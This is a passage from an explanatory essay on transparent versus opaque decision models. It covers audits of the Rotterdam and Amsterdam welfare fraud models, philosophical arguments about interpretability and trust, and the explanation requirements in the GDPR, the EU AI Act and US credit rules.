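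Some of the findings came from documents and data. The inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance. The code contained a bias test that the city confirmed nobody had used. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. Age was by far the most important feature, but the training data included just 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

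The reporters made other findings by running the model. They made two copies of the data, recorded everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag people when they were recorded as women. When the reporters changed everyone's recorded Dutch from good to poor, the model was 2.2 times as likely to flag them.

This method can separate the effect of a trait from the effects of other traits that tend to accompany it. Parents were over-represented among the flagged by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the reporters gave everyone in the data one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the recorded sex to female raised the score by almost 0.02, so other features must have partly hidden the penalty for being a woman.

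Nobody had to follow the 500 trees to discover this, but a transparent model would have given a more complete answer. In Rotterdam's model, the effect of one feature depended on all the others. For example, being a woman added 0.018 to the average score of people with children and 0.022 to that of people without. The reporters could test only a few of the possible combinations, and some of the people they invented were implausible, such as someone over 60 with a young child. In an additive model without pair terms, being a woman would have added the same amount to everyone's log-odds, and the reporters could have looked up that amount.

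The city withheld the records showing which people in the training data had broken the rules, so the reporters could show that the model flagged some groups more often than others, but not that it was wrong about them more often.

### Amsterdam's transparent model

Amsterdam's system, Smart Check, was a transparent model. Lighthouse Reports, which received the code and documentation, identifies it as an explainable boosting machine with 15 features. Smart Check scored each new welfare application, and the city sent applications scoring above 0.56 for further investigation.

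The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces an article about the city's Smart Check system by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Because the city shared several versions of the model, the reporters could build a hypothetical applicant and see how it would score her. They could also see that its features included assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. The city had also avoided postcodes, since these can reveal a person's ethnicity.

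From reading the model, one might have expected it to treat Dutch and foreign applicants alike. The outcomes showed otherwise. The city ran the first version on past applications and had staff check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
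| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and retrained the model with different weights for past cases from Western and non-Western applicants. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely disappeared, but parents who cared for children full time became even more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

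In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city then used Smart Check on live applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men, whereas the first version had wrongly flagged men more often. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly any more likely to find a problem. The city abandoned the project that November.

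No one could have predicted this reversal by reading the curves, because the city had already tested the retrained version and found it much fairer. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the change either. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from earlier ones, or staff may have judged them differently. The model's formula contains no information about these possibilities.

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed tests that the city ran for them. At each stage of the project, they received tables of right and wrong flags for eight demographic categories, such as gender and citizenship. They had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Even so, the reporters learned more about errors from these tables than they could in Rotterdam, where they had the whole model and nearly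 all the data, but not the outcomes.

### What a readable model still hides

A model can learn a weight from biased labels, and that weight looks like any other. In Rotterdam's training data, people were labelled as fraudulent even if they had broken a rule by mistake. Some of these people had been checked at random, but others had been investigated because of anonymous tips or in campaigns that targeted, for example, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports explains that if tips uncover more fraud than campaigns do, and more of the tips are about women, the model will associate women with fraud even if men and women cheat equally often.

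Amsterdam admitted that its label, which recorded whether an application was worth investigating, was open to interpretation. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) finds that data on pretrial risk in American courts can contain many measurement biases and errors. An auditor can test the labels by having people re-examine a random sample of cases. When Rotterdam investigated recipients at random, about 21% had broken a rule, compared with about half of the people in the training data.

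A list of features also doesn't show which ones act as proxies by standing in for a protected trait. In Rotterdam, passing the Dutch language requirement was closely related to ethnic background, even though it sounds like a fact about education. The city later decided that it could not defend using this feature. Amsterdam removed every proxy it could think of, but the first version of its model still wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. An auditor needs data on protected traits to find proxies, but an organisation may not have collected this data, and Datta and colleagues note that American lenders generally aren't allowed to.

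People can also use a model for something it was not designed to do. Flores and colleagues object that the COMPAS scales for reoffending were meant for people on probation or parole, but Broward County also applied them to defendants awaiting trial. A defendant could read the complete formula without learning that it was not designed for cases like his. Green adds in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that using a risk score creates many new points where officials use discretion. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a case study of an opaque fraud model in a large Dutch city, argues for explaining the whole decision system, not only the model.

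The cut-off is part of that system. In Amsterdam's training data, more than half of the cases were worth investigating, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports suspects that a cut-off of 0.56 was therefore too low for real applicants. An auditor who checked all 15 features and found nothing wrong could still have missed this unless she also counted how many people the city was about to investigate.

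## When should a decision be left only to a transparent model, and what does the law require?

The main European and American rules on automated decisions require explanations but not intrinsically transparent models, and an organisation can often produce explanations for an opaque model too. Whether the law should go further depends on what justifies using a model on people. The justification could be that no transparent model performs as well, that tests show the model works, or that the people it affects can understand and challenge the result.

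### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use an opaque model if a transparent one performs equally well. Selling an opaque model in those circumstances could count as false advertising. One of her reasons is that companies have little incentive to make their models simple or easy to check. A company earns money from each risk score it sells, but it doesn't suffer if a wrong entry in an overcomplicated form keeps someone in prison.

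Rudin concedes that transparent models can take more work, but she thinks the effort is worth it to avoid a flawed model. Since a company can hardly charge for each prediction from a formula anyone can use, she suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. She also warns that an overly broad ban could drive companies out of areas where machine learning might do good.

Her second, weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. They would have to try those methods to do so, and others could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of readability.

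How often the ban would apply depends on the data. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study of nearly 100 datasets in which a more explainable model could replace an opaque one without loss of accuracy in almost 70% of cases. It also depends on what "equally well" means. Suppose a bank tests two models on 2,000 applicants, and the points score makes eight more mistakes than the tree ensemble. A ban with no margin would let the bank use the ensemble because of those eight mistakes, even though the difference could disappear with another sample. The bank would have to use the points score if the margin were one percentage point, or 20 applicants.

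A bank that makes little effort to find a good transparent model may conclude that none is good enough. A reported comparison between transparent and opaque models depends on the same effort. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to keep organisations careful, but critics can expose a poor comparison only if they can repeat it. A regulator could require results for several well-tuned transparent methods and let outside researchers use the test data.

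### Tested performance as a justification

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, used these examples to argue that medicine rightly relies on treatments that trials have shown to work, even if nobody can explain them. He thought requiring medical AI to be explainable could harm patients if it made the AI less accurate.

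Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that a doctor is justified in believing an opaque model's results if the model has been reliable, which people can establish through validation, robustness tests, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that believing a result doesn't settle what the doctor should do about it. Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects to treating interpretability as a goal, because people usually want it for some further purpose, such as detecting discrimination, and can often achieve that purpose in other ways.

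Oh and Jin accept part of this position. They agree that a record of accurate predictions justifies relying on further predictions about the population tested, but not drawing conclusions about causes.

The comparison with medicines sets a higher standard than most models meet. A drug trial gives the treatment to some patients and not to others, and records what happens to both groups. The usual test of a model compares its predictions with past outcomes, which doesn't show what will happen once people act on those predictions. The pneumonia networks predicted past deaths very well, but using them to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma. A hospital that took London's comparison seriously would run a trial of the decisions it makes with the model.

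### Is interpretability necessary for trust?

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Like Jacovi and colleagues, he bases trust on a contract, which he defines as specified behaviour on specified cases, such as finding nine in ten tumours among one hospital's patients. A model's trustworthiness is then the probability that it will fulfil the contract, given the available evidence about its behaviour.

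Shen distinguishes four levels of access to a model:

- At level 0, a person doesn't know that the model exists, although it may be making decisions about her.
- At level 1, she knows about it but can run it only to a limited extent.
- At level 2, she can run it as often as she likes but can't see inside.
- At level 3, she can run it and also understand how it works.

Shen considers interpretability unnecessary because a contract concerns only what the model does. Anyone with level 2 access can measure that on any cases and by any standard they choose, without the understanding that level 3 adds. He also considers interpretability insufficient, because reading a complicated model without running it provides only theory. Programmers may trust a few lines of code after reading them, but they test a large program, and scientists test a drug on patients however convincing the theory behind it.

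He accepts that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed to evaluate a model, and that it helps when people can't specify in advance everything they want from one. He also admits that testing can take enormous effort. But he points out that an explanation creates a new problem if nobody knows whether to trust it, and that a weak transparent model may deserve less trust than a strong opaque one.

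One objection is that the people with most at stake rarely have level 2 access. A bank can run its model as often as it likes, while an applicant may not even know the model exists. Shen mainly discusses people's trust in tools they control themselves. He only briefly considers tools that others use on them, for which he thinks regulation and openness about engineering will be crucial. Decisions about loans, welfare and parole use tools of this second kind, so the argument doesn't show that an applicant can do without a readable model.

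Testers also need to know what to test. The pneumonia researchers could have run their networks with and without asthma, but they had a reason to do so only because they had noticed asthma in a readable rule. And running a model, however often, doesn't show how its decisions turn out. Amsterdam could run its welfare model whenever it wanted, but it discovered the reversed bias only by using the model on new applicants and checking the results.

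The claim that interpretability is not enough to justify trust needs a different defence for small models. Anyone who has the bank's points table can run it by hand, so we can't separate reading the model from running it in the way Shen imagines. Reading the table is still not enough to justify trust, because it doesn't show how often people with two points default.

### Reasons that people can use

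In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people affected by a decision must be given the justification for it, because they have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to know the rules behind important decisions so they can plan around them, correct errors, and object to bad ones. This applies to decisions by human officials as much as to those by models, and the explanation must cover both how the rules produced the decision and what is supposed to justify them.

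On this view, a correct decision can still wrong someone. Even if the bank's model rightly predicts that an applicant will default, she can't learn from its excellent record whether to reduce her debts or wait until her credit history is longer. She can see this directly from the points score. She could also learn it from a counterfactual that the bank has checked on its ensemble, so the view doesn't by itself rule out opaque models. But a counterfactual about debt won't show that the ensemble also penalised her for her postcode, which she might have wanted to challenge.

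### Hard cases for each position

Suppose two models examine scans of 10,000 people, 200 of whom have a tumour, and raise the same number of false alarms. The transparent model misses 60 tumours and the opaque one misses 30. Rudin's ban would not apply, although she says she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needs a completely opaque model. Those who rely on tested performance would choose the opaque model, and it is hard to see why the 30 extra patients whose tumours it finds should prefer the transparent one. These patients would also lose little explanation, because a biopsy can confirm the result and a doctor can explain the biopsy.

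Now suppose that an opaque model makes 300 fewer mistakes than a transparent one in deciding which of 10,000 defendants to detain before trial. Unlike a patient who can have a biopsy, a detained defendant has no test that can show the prediction about him was right, so understandable reasons matter much more to him. But choosing the transparent model means accepting 300 more mistakes, some of which will keep harmless people in jail. Vredenburgh's argument explains the benefit of understandable reasons, but not how many extra mistakes that benefit would justify.

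A change of population is a harder problem for those who rely on tests. Rudin reports that Zech and colleagues found a network for x-rays was picking up the word "portable" in the images. The word described the x-ray machine, not the patient, so the network could do much worse at a hospital with different machines. Shen agrees that good results at one hospital support conclusions only about that hospital's patients. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, gives the example of a friend who learned to drive in an American suburb. Kearns trusted him with the car until the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco.

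The comparison with medicines is weaker here as well. The body chemistry that a drug acts on changes little from year to year, whereas loan defaults depend on jobs, interest rates and the bank's own policies. A model that passed every test during a boom may therefore need retesting in a recession. Transparency can help show which changes are dangerous. If a points score rewards people for staying at one address, its developer can foresee trouble when the bank starts lending to students. But Amsterdam's model was transparent too, and nobody foresaw its reversal. Rudin herself thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem with "portable".

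If nobody can inspect a model, it may be impossible to learn from its failures. Rudin reports that during the 2018 California wildfires, BreezoMeter's proprietary model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed it was dangerously bad and people were reporting ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out whether the model failed because the fires were unlike anything in its training data or for some other reason.

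The third case is a readable rule that is unjust. The parole score of 1928 counted being a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. Suppose this item did improve the score's predictions. Rudin's ban would allow the score because it concerns only opaque models, although she argues that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable one. Someone who tests only for accuracy would approve it. Shen would let people write fairness into the contract, but he notes that fairness has dozens of definitions, some of which contradict each other.

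Vredenburgh's position handles this case best, because officials would have to admit that they use the item and say what justifies it. Even so, the prisoner could understand the rule perfectly, object to it and stay in prison. He also needs a law against such rules, or an appeal body that can strike them down.

These cases suggest that the argument for allowing only transparent models is strongest where tests are least informative. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Part of the evidence that would justify an opaque model is therefore missing, and the person affected has a particular need to check the grounds for the decision. If a transparent model is also nearly as accurate, there is little reason to use the opaque one. The balance favours opaque models for reading scans,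 because hospitals usually find out later whether a patient had a tumour and transparent models are much less accurate.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

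This right doesn't depend on the type of model. If a bank applies its five-line points score without human involvement, article 22 covers the refusal just as it would a refusal by the ensemble. Buying scores from another company doesn't necessarily let a lender avoid article 22 either. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the score itself can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

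Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the score she received indicated very good credit standing.

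An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the woman who had been scored should get the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought Dun & Bradstreet should also list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

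The CJEU instead held that she was entitled to a concise and understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data were used and how.

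The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The explanation the judges suggested is close to a counterfactual, so a bank could probably meet the requirement with a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model. A bank with a transparent model could still fail to meet it by sending her only a long regression formula.

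The words "actually applied" rule out some explanations. Rudin had complained that it was unclear whether European law required explanations to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. After this ruling, a bank could hardly defend explaining its refusals with a surrogate model that reached the same decisions on grounds the original model never used. But the Court didn't set a standard for how closely an approximate explanation must match the model, and it didn't discuss LIME, SHAP or similar methods.

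### Two articles of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses in this class, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 13 sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must do for the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. Under the current text, published on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. It must come with instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe features that help to explain its output, which implies that some lawful systems may have none.

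A bank's supplier could therefore use a post-hoc explanation tool to help meet article 13, but it would still have to provide the rest of the instructions. Another part of the Act also shows that opaque models are allowed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the kinds of technology that outside assessors of high-risk systems can be approved to assess. The list includes expert systems, machine learning on images and generative AI, and most of the last two are opaque.

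The same amendment postponed article 13, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main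 elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so article 86 can help people whom article 22 of the GDPR leaves out, such as an applicant whose loan officer looked at the score and then refused her. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Post-hoc methods could supply some of this explanation, such as which features counted most, but they can't describe the system's role. The bank would have to say what the officer saw, whether she could overrule the score, and what else she considered. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which is more than the article states.

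Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment left this date unchanged. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk don't apply to Annex III until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, not just the postponed articles. A bank could therefore argue that an applicant whom its existing system refuses today has no claim under article 86 and would have to rely on the GDPR.

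### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before the debate about opaque models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons, and it isn't enough for a lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

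According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender can choose how to select the reasons. One acceptable method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. Under this method, the first reason for the applicant in the earlier logistic regression example would be debt.

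SHAP also compares a person with a baseline, so a lender could use it to choose the reasons for an opaque model's refusal. But it is hard to show that these are the right reasons. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender may not use a model if the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for the model's refusals. The Bureau acknowledged that some lenders use post-hoc methods, but warned that these produce approximations, which may be impossible to check for less interpretable models.

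The duty to give specific reasons comes from the act and Regulation B. The circular only interprets that law, so lenders must give specific reasons whatever the status of the bureau's guidance.

The American duty is narrower than the European one in an important respect. In the United States, "debt too high in relation to income" can be an adequate reason even if the applicant never learns how much lower her debt would have to be. Regulation B doesn't require a counterfactual, which would include that figure.

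### Do some jurisdictions allow only white-box models?

Neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor the GDPR restricts organisations to white-box models. An INSEAD Knowledge article cites both laws for the common claim that white-box models are the only option where the law requires organisations to explain their models' decisions. The same article suggests that a company with an opaque model could build a white-box proxy to explain it approximately.

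| Rule | Who must get what | When it applies | Could a post-hoc explanation satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, article 15 with article 22 | The person affected: the procedure and principles actually applied | Now | Probably, if it is accurate and easy to understand |
| AI Act, article 13 | The deployer: enough transparency and information to interpret the output | From December 2027 or August 2028 | In part, alongside the required instructions |
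| AI Act, article 86 | The person affected: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since August 2026, but with doubtful effect so far | In part; the system's role needs a separate account |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The refused applicant: the specific principal reasons | Now | Yes, if it identifies the factors that really counted |

If a lender can't find accurate reasons for its model's refusals, it can't lawfully use that model to refuse people credit in the United States, and it would have similar legal trouble in Europe. A cautious lender may choose a points score because it can read the reasons for a refusal directly from the table of points. But it could also keep an ensemble model and spend the money on checking the explanations of its decisions.

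None of these rules includes either of Rudin's proposals. Article 13 will require providers to state how accurate their own systems are, but not how well a transparent model would do on the same task. A bank deciding whether to buy an opaque model will still have to make that comparison itself.
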